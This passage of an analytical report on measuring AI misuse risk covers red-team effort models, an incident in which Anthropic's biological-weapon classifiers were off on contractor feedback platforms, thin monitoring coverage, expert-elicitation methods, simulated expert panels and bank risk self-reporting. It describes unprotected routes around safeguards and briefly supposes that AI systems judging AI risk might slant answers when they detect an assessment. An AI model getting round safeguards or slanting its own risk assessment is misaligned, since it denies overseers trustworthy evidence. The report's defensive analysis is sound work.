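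This makes the method unusually easy to check. A developer can publish its forecast before releasing a model and compare it with the results after a million requests, without waiting for a disaster. The method's main weakness as a measure of misuse is that it assumes later requests will resemble the tested ones. That assumption holds fairly well for ordinary users who stumble on a harmful answer, but not for determined attackers, who look for requests unlike any the developer tested.

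### From effort to harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025), a hypothetical developer pays a red team to get harmful help from an AI model and records how much effort it takes. The developer then puts this figure into a model of how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed with and without AI.

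Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Each year 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, one of them succeeds. If they all had the model without safeguards, five would succeed, so the model could add four successes a year. Red-teamers find that getting past the safeguards takes 60 days of work, and the developer estimates that only one attacker in ten would persist that long. The others carry on without the model, so it adds 0.4 successes a year instead of four.

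If someone later finds a method that takes only ten days, and half of the attackers would persist that long, the figure rises to two a year. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer keeps red-teaming after release and keeps updating the estimate with the results. If the risk rises above a preset limit, the developer must respond, for example by fixing the weakness or restricting access.

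This approach converts a red-team result into expected harm more convincingly than a failure rate per request does, because it includes both what attackers gain and how many give up. It also gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Another red team could test the 60-day figure. The share of attackers who would persist for 60 days is much harder to test, because few attackers are known and they have good reason to hide. In the example, raising that share from one in ten to three in ten would triple the added harm, even with the same red-team results.

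### A safeguard that was switched off

The calculation by Clymer and colleagues also depends on the safeguards running wherever an attacker might use the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, announced the company's strongest safeguards at the time. They included classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic tested these with human red-teamers, automated evaluations and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

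These filters were missing from May 2025 until April 2026 on the human feedback platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The Next Web, quoting the company's August 2026 risk report, says about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. According to a footnote in the report, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

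A label meant for internal traffic had switched off the classifiers' blocking. It had also switched off the logging of their flags, so finding suspicious conversations required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic's February report had based its rating for known weapons partly on classifiers "assessed via bug bounties and other red teaming". However good those tests were, they all examined classifiers that were switched on. The report had also not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

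A simple formula shows how much such a gap can matter. If a share u of attackers' requests goes through an unprotected route and the safeguard fails on a share f of the rest, the overall failure rate is

u + (1 − u)f

If f is 1 in 10,000 and u is 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the red-team estimate. Halving f would then lower the total by less than 5%. u should measure the share of attackers' requests that take an unprotected route, which could be far higher than the share of all traffic if attackers learned about the gap. Mowshowitz says that if someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used an unprotected route rather than a jailbreak.

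Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because serious help with a weapon would take sustained work and most conversations were short.

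That conclusion is plausible, but the review is weaker evidence for it than the numbers make it seem. The 30 transcripts reviewed, out of 378, were clean, but up to about 35 of the rest could still be bad, at 95% confidence. The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention because, according to the same footnote, an attacker could have got in through a red-teaming job, which would have given them an innocent explanation for asking about weapons.

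The review also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which the published accounts don't report. Even if people read a random sample of 100,000 unflagged exchanges and found no problem, there could still be about 4,000 harmful ones among 133 million.

The August report describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It says the eleven-month gap suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a reason to set u above zero even when nobody knows of a gap.

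Monitoring can also leave traffic unchecked. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use checked only 0.2% of traffic on the systems where the recent cyber incidents happened. At that rate, even a monitor that never made a mistake would have only about a 50% chance of catching at least one of 350 harmful exchanges. Testing the monitor on known bad examples would not reveal this gap, because the monitor would check every example in the test.

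Developers can measure coverage much more easily than attackers' skill. They can list every route to a model, send harmless test requests that the classifiers should always block, and record how many get through. On any day in those eleven months, one such request through a contractor's account would have revealed that the classifiers were off.

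## How far can expert judgement fill the gaps?

A developer can measure whether its model solves hacking puzzles, but nobody has data showing how much that ability raises a criminal gang's chance of breaking into a hospital's network. Murray and colleagues concede that no objectively verifiable data link a benchmark score to this kind of increase, known as uplift. Controlled trials could supply some data, but researchers can't recruit a state's spies for them, and a trial of today's models doesn't measure next year's. Estimators therefore ask experts to judge how much a model would help attackers.

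Jackson and colleagues think this reliance on experts is partly meant to compensate for tests that measure the wrong things. They warn that too much of it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probability judgements, is designed to limit that problem.

### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

The oldest common procedure is Delphi, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes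 three to four months.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method with open discussion. Experts make private estimates, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates without pressing the group to agree.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and they are 70% confident that the true value lies between 10% and 40%. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, an analyst can widen both sides in proportion until it represents 90% confidence, which gives about 7% to 46%.

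Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it also makes people agree more whether or not they become more accurate. In one ransomware study that used the IDEA protocol, the experts' disagreement fell by about a quarter between rounds on Lorenz and Fritz's measure, but nobody knows whether their answers became more accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. In the "classical model" that the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts instead start with "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't, such as how many ransomware complaints the FBI received last year. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the real questions.

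For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

If sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, the expert's departure from perfect calibration is

D = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty interval adds zero. With N questions, the calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

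An expert could be calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information:

K = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the question's whole range that interval k covers. The analyst averages K over the questions. Narrower intervals around the median raise the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × K, or zero if C falls below a cutoff. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst can fix the cutoff in advance, often at 0.05, or choose the one that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. With a cutoff, the weight is also a proper scoring rule in the long run, so experts gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs.

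For example, suppose Anna and Ben answer ten seed questions, with the answers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Both always give a median of 50, but Anna's 90% range is 20 to 80 and Ben's is 40 to 60. The true answers are 25, 35, 43, 46, 48, 52, 55, 58, 70 and 85.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| 2ND | 1.50 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score C | 0.68 | 0.10 |
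| Information score K | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| C × K | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 57% | 43% |

Four of the ten answers fall outside Ben's ranges, when only about one should. His calibration score is just over a seventh of Anna's, but his information score is five times hers because his ranges are narrow, so he keeps 43% of the weight.

If the answers of 43 and 58 had instead been 38 and 62, Ben would have missed six. His calibration score would drop to 0.002 and his weight to about 1%, or to zero with a cutoff of 0.05. Anna's scores would not change. With only ten questions, a change in two answers can reduce an expert's influence from almost half to almost none.

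### Does weighting by performance work?

The main evidence for Cooke's method comes from *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which covers 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. When Colson and Cooke scored the combined forecasts on the same seed questions that had set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 studies. Reusing the questions favours performance weighting, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting then won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have a probability of about 0.001.

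However, the overall score used to compare the forecasts multiplied calibration by information. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored only about 75% as high on calibration as the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. A company planning an ordinary investment might accept that trade, but a regulator worried about catastrophes has reason to prefer the wider, better-calibrated forecast, because ranges that are too narrow leave out the worst outcomes.

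Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, had earlier held back one question at a time and found no convincing advantage for performance weighting. Cooke's defenders reply that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Colson and Cooke reduce the bias by holding back more questions at a time, but their test is not independent, since Cooke invented the method and helped choose the measure of success.

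Even a clear win would not show whether the skill carries over to events without precedent. Seed questions need known answers, so they cover things that have already happened. An expert may know the ransomware record well but have no special insight into whether a terrorist group would use a new AI model. Ten seed questions also barely test an expert's judgement of extremes, since the answer should fall outside a calibrated expert's 90% range only about once. They give almost no evidence of whether that expert can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

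The AI panels described below did not use Cooke's performance weights. They took medians or gave every expert equal weight.

### Panels on cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to contribute to their model of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. A full set was 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. To save time, the researchers skipped factors whose baseline probability was already 85% or more. Skilled forecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

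The researchers could not check the answers against real attacks, so they looked at whether the experts' uncertainty made sense. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts seemed to allow for the possibility that they were wrong, while others hardly did. This tests only coherence, because the whole group could be wrong.

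Some individual answers also contained apparent mistakes. One expert put a factor at a third of the baseline the researchers had supplied, which would mean that AI greatly hindered attackers. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Two expert panels can disagree even when they answer the same questions, and a developer that consults only one won't see the disagreement. In an earlier study by Murray and colleagues, two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with AI systems of different abilities. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, against a baseline of 25%.

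The worm study by Halstead and Righetti had an even smaller expert panel. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, answered both waves of the survey, but the number of cybersecurity experts fell from eight in the first wave to four in the second. Participants could not discuss the questions or revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons.

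Respondents in the second wave estimated, for each type of attacker, how likely it was that at least one would be willing to release a destructive worm within a year, if able to. The table compares their median answers with Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
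| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The three groups also disagreed about whether a team of ten could develop the necessary exploit without further progress in AI. The median estimates were 6% for Halstead and Righetti, 1% for the experts and 25% for the superforecasters. Multiplying each group's ability and willingness figures gives 0.24%, 0.6% and 22.5%, so the highest product is more than 90 times the lowest. There were only four experts, so replacing one could have changed their medians substantially.

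### Biological forecasts and their results

Researchers have been able to check some forecasts about AI and biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

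Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the study's thresholds, for long answers to questions about biological threats. The worm study's forecasts of AI progress also now look too late.

If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the risk was already 1.5% when the study appeared. But people who imagine a distant milestone may also picture the other changes they expect by then, including much better AI in general. The experts' 1.5% may therefore apply to that imagined future and not to the world of 2025.

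A later survey supports the same conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The comparison is loose because the panels were different, but a developer should not treat an expert's "if X, then 1.5%" as settled once X happens.

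The later survey was designed mainly to test whether participants could predict the share of novices who completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

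Chance in the trial does not explain the error, because the AI group's result is consistent with a true rate of at most about 13%, less than half the median forecast. The superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The biology forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. AI did well on a difficult test sooner than experts expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected. A regulator therefore could not correct the forecasts by raising or lowering every estimate.

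Parry and colleagues also provide a rare test of whether accuracy on a checkable question helps with an uncheckable one. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results put the yearly outbreak risk at a median of 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%. But these forecasters still disagreed widely about the risk, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

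Learning the result didn't settle the matter either. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a repeat in which AI raised laboratory success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, little more than double the earlier 0.3%.

They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts are more useful to an outsider than another estimate of the yearly outbreak risk, because a new trial could prove them wrong.

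### A Delphi study of 272 experts

A larger panel reduces the influence of any one person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They put weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to misuse, above 10% even if developers and governments adopted practical safeguards.

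These figures are far higher than those in the biology surveys, largely because the questions differ. A yearly risk of 0.3% is about 1.5% over five years, and it covers only epidemics. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. By Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime would reach the $100 billion threshold in one year, even without a major attack.

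The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89%, even using the minimum figures of 10% for 18 of them and 5% for the other six. If they overlap heavily, the chance could be much lower.

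A large panel also doesn't correct errors that its experts share. The study puts the chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the researchers measured the panel's average belief, and the true risk could lie well outside it. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The study is better evidence of which risks experts worry about most than of how likely any of those risks is.

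### Experts simulated by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model play several invented identities for eight of their nine cyberattack models.

The answers often resemble human ones, at least for probabilities. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Lorenz and Fritz ran simulated panels on the earlier malware questions. The averages from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 percentage points, and the averages from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8 points. Both differences were smaller than the one between the two human panels.

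Because a forecast can match people's forecasts and still be wrong, Lorenz and Fritz also used questions with known answers. They gave each simulated panel the scores of various AI systems on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to predict the score of one system they had left out. The two leading models' predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other systems' average score.

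When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, and the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. The simulated experts were apparently relying on what they knew about which AI systems are strong. That knowledge is useful, but it reveals little about how attackers behave. The researchers had no data on real attacks to test the experts' judgements about attackers.

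Simulated experts are also less diverse than their descriptions suggest. In the ransomware study, different identities on the same model disagreed by 2.4 percentage points per question at first, but by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of the others' answers. The same identity on two different models still disagreed by 4.4 points. Five simulated experts from one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than a panel. Their ranges are unreliable too, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases on the benchmark questions.

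Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity. An AI system that estimates the danger of AI may share the blind spots of the system it is judging, because developers build both in similar ways from similar data. If Claude underestimated how useful its own answers were to a criminal, a panel of simulated experts running on Claude might make the same mistake. More capable systems might also recognise that they are in a risk assessment and slant their answers. Using a rival company's model would reduce the risk of shared blind spots but not remove it.

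Simulation is easier to check in one respect. An outsider with the same model and instructions can repeat the whole exercise and see how changing one assumption affects the result, which nobody can do with nine busy cybersecurity experts. But a developer can also repeat it privately 50 times and publish the lowest result, so outsiders would need a record of every run.

### How a developer could bias a panel

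A developer could get a low estimate from a panel of honest experts, most easily by choosing who is on it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005% or less. A panel drawn only from that quarter would give a median at least 60 times lower than the full panel's 0.3%. A developer that didn't know the experts' views in advance could instead commission several panels and publish the lowest median. If each panel's median is as likely to be above the wider field's as below it, the lowest of five has a 97% chance of being below the field's.

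An independent body can prevent much of this by choosing the panel under published criteria and registering it before anyone gives an estimate. It should also report how many people it invited and how many refused, as Murray and colleagues did. Of the 43 people they invited, 34 declined, and the nine who accepted may differ from the rest. Paying experts the same whatever they answer, and barring those who depend on the developer for work, would remove some less obvious pressures.

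Wording can have as large an effect as selection. In the ransomware study, the experts estimated how much money a successful attack would extort. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts started from the product of these two figures, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The unintended ambiguity had lowered the starting point by 70%, and a developer could deliberately introduce a similar ambiguity to lower its risk estimates.

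Halstead and Righetti tested their questions twice on a small group and revised them before the main survey. An independent organiser could go further by giving each half of a panel a different wording and publishing both results. The organiser should also choose the averaging method before collecting answers. If eight experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.2%, so a developer that sees the answers first can reduce its estimate twelvefold by choosing the median. Publishing each expert's anonymous answers and reasons lets outsiders recalculate the result and check whether the facilitator's summary left out an inconvenient argument.

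The evidence in the briefing is harder to check. A developer might include its successful red-team tests and omit the failures, or show the panel its own estimate first. Halstead and Righetti left their numbers out of the 16-page briefing to avoid anchoring anyone. By contrast, the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* had presumably just read its figures when they gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar to the report's, but this agreement is weaker support than it would have been if they had answered first.

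Experts should be able to question the developer's staff, request further test results and hear from someone who thinks the risk is higher. A signed list of what the developer supplied and withheld would help an investigator later. But these steps would not reveal what the developer itself has missed. A panel that met in February 2026 to judge Anthropic's biological safeguards could have asked for every red-team result and still not learned that the filters were off for tens of thousands of contractors.

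## Did banks report their own risk honestly?

Large banks have reported their own trading risk to regulators since the late 1990s, under rules that let a bank save money by reporting a lower figure. Their trading makes or loses money every working day, so supervisors can compare each day's estimate with the actual profit or loss.

The estimate, called value at risk (VaR), is the loss a bank says its trading will exceed on a stated share of days, here 1%. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

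Each bank calculates VaR with its own model, and the result determines how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) it must hold against trading. The bank usually multiplies its one-day VaR by the square root of ten to estimate the risk over ten days, then multiplies the result by at least 3. A one-day VaR of $50 million means holding at least $474 million in capital. Banks prefer to fund themselves with debt, so they benefit immediately from a lower VaR.

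### Counting the bad days

The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the check on this system. The Committee, now spelled Basel, is an international body of bank supervisors. Under the framework, supervisors count exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss was larger than its VaR, over the latest 250 trading days (about a year). They then place the bank in one of three zones based on the count.

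| Zone | Exceptions in a year | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85, rising with each exception |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor will normally raise the multiplier unless the bank shows that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is nearly automatic, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

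An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but it will sometimes produce five by chance. The next table gives the probability of each zone, assuming the days are independent. The second column shows how far below the correct figure the bank's VaR would have to be to produce that many exceptions if its trading results were normally distributed.

| True share of days with an exception | VaR too low by | Green | Yellow | Red |
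|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with an accurate risk model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, while a bank with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of staying in it. The Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off would reliably separate bad models from good ones, so it chose three zones. It considered an imperfect test better than leaving everything to supervisors' judgement.

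The penalties were also mild. The Committee set the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Suppose a bank understates its VaR by 12% and has five exceptions. Its multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4, and 3.4 times 88% of the true VaR is almost exactly 3 times the true VaR. The bank then holds about the same capital as an honest one, and it keeps whatever it saved before the supervisor noticed. A bank that understates its VaR by 29% and gets the maximum multiplier of 4 still holds about 5% less capital than an honest bank. The real deterrent was the risk of closer supervision or of losing permission to use the model.

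### What happened when banks ran short of capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses VaR figures and exceptions from the public reports of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks. Its 497 observations, from 2002 to 2013, each cover one bank in one quarter. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average.

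| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |

Over the whole period the banks look well calibrated, even slightly cautious. But their exceptions were concentrated in the financial crisis, when they had almost two and a half times as many as they should have had, including 25 at UBS in one quarter.

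Markets were unusually volatile in those years, so a rise in exceptions doesn't by itself show dishonesty. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks had the most exceptions. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' money as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

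More exceptions at a weak bank mean that its VaR was too low for the risks it was taking. Bigger gambles alone would not explain the result, because they should raise the bank's VaR along with its losses and leave the rate of exceptions at 1%.

Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower than that of a truthful bank understated its VaR by about 20%, assuming normally distributed returns. That would cut its capital requirement for trading by a fifth, or about $330 million at the banks' 2008 average of $1.67 billion. The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger where banks had more to gain from reporting a low VaR: at banks with large trading businesses, at banks whose share price had recently fallen, and in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

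### Motive or bad modelling?

Much of this could have an innocent explanation. Some banks may have been badly prepared for the crisis, so they lost money, which reduced their equity, and their models kept failing. Low equity and exceptions would then occur together even if no bank had deliberately understated its risk.

Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones to try to separate the two explanations. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect about one more in the next, which would leave it at four and still green, so it has a strong reason to report cautiously. A bank with four can expect to reach five and enter the yellow zone anyway, where it faces extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception. The quality of a bank's model should not change abruptly between three exceptions and four, so if exceptions jump at that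 point, the change in incentives is the more likely cause.

They did jump. Banks on the green side averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for those on the yellow side. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

The raw jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bank with a bad model will have many exceptions in one quarter and the next. Low equity predicted exceptions more strongly on the yellow side, which is better evidence because we would expect it if banks were saving capital. But only 24 of the 445 observations in this test were on that side, and the difference had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

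As a check, the researchers tested false boundaries at three, five and six exceptions and found no significant effect at any of them. In the full sample, though, the estimates at the false boundaries were about 60% as large as the estimate at the real one, too close to tell apart with so little data. The real boundary stands out more among banks with two to seven past exceptions, but that comparison has only 67 observations.

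The main result also comes almost entirely from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and controlled for differences between banks and quarters, they found no clear link between equity and exceptions. This fits their view that banks understate risk when capital is scarce, but it also fits the innocent explanation. Two other checks favour their view. The link remained when they dropped only 2007, which gave banks time to repair models broken by the first shock, and when they controlled for each bank's recent exceptions. Motive probably played a part, but the boundary test cannot show how large.

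### The same borrower, two estimates

Bank loans allow a cleaner comparison, because two banks often lend to the same company. Since 2007, European rules have let large banks set the capital they hold against a loan using their own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the change in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new approach.

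Those 45 banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not.

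Default estimates for loans under the new rules were also too low in absolute terms. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank's model predicted defaults on 2% of loans, the actual rate might be 2.5% to 3%. Estimates for loans still under the old rules showed no such bias. If the banks had used actual default rates for the loans under the new rules, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the part of those loans not covered by collateral.

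The largest proportional errors were in the loans that banks rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Some of this gap would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by their estimates puts accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But honest errors should also put overestimates in the highest group, making defaults there lower than estimated, and they were 1.2 times the estimates. Banks had the most to gain from underestimating risk at the low end, where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital under the rules.

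Interest rates suggest that the banks knew their loans under the new rules were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the others, and the difference held for loans to the same company. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of their sample, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the loans under the new rules were safer.

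The errors were concentrated in loans that banks made after the new rules took effect. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its risk estimate did not change significantly, so banks did not simply lower the numbers already on their books. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have stopped entering unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, into models that supervisors had already approved. An auditor looking for altered figures would probably have found none.

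### How a defensible choice lowers the figure

Banks have similar discretion over their VaR models. A common method, historical simulation, applies the price changes of past days to the bank's current holdings. With 500 past days, the 1% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest resulting loss. A bank that uses 500 calm days will get a lower figure than one that goes back far enough to include a crash, and both can describe their method truthfully.

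In early 2007 Credit Suisse adopted a more cautious method of modelling certain risks from shares. According to the bank's own report, which Begley and colleagues reproduce, the new method would have raised its VaR at the end of 2006 from 89 million to 105 million Swiss francs, an increase of 18% for the same holdings.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks' reported risk differed systematically with their choice of simulation method, holding period and amount of past data, and that banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Even if a supervisor approved each choice on its merits, the weakest banks could still report the lowest risk.

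Banks can also revise a model after supervisors have approved it. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, counted 252 revisions at 17 banks between 2002 and 2019, of which at least 146 lowered capital requirements. Where banks published the amounts, revisions that lowered the requirement saved an average of more than $125 million a quarter, and those that raised it cost just over $50 million. The extra capital required as a penalty for exceptions averaged about $11 million. Banks with more exceptions in the past year were less likely to switch to a stricter model, the opposite of what the penalties were meant to achieve.

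### Caution in calm years

Some of those revisions may have made the figures more accurate. Outside the crisis, banks had far fewer exceptions than an accurate model would produce, about a seventh of the expected number in 2002–2006 and a quarter in 2010–2013. Sizova finds the same pattern up to 2019. A bank whose VaR is too high holds more capital than the rules require, so this caution apparently cost the banks money. The zones may explain the caution, since a bank well below five exceptions avoids a supervisor's questions.

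The record may exaggerate how cautious banks were. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees, commissions and gains from trading within the day, none of which VaR is meant to cover. If a bank with a VaR of $50 million loses $55 million on its holdings but earns $10 million in fees, it records a loss of only $45 million and therefore no exception. Frésard and colleagues found that this practice can let a faulty model pass. The Basle Committee had warned in 1996 that fee income could hide a model's problems, but it let national supervisors decide which profits to emphasise.

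The banks' caution in calm years was also a poor predictor of what came next. At the end of 2006, a supervisor could reasonably have concluded from five years with hardly any exceptions that the banks were overstating their risk. Within three years, the same group of banks had far too many exceptions.

### What regulators changed

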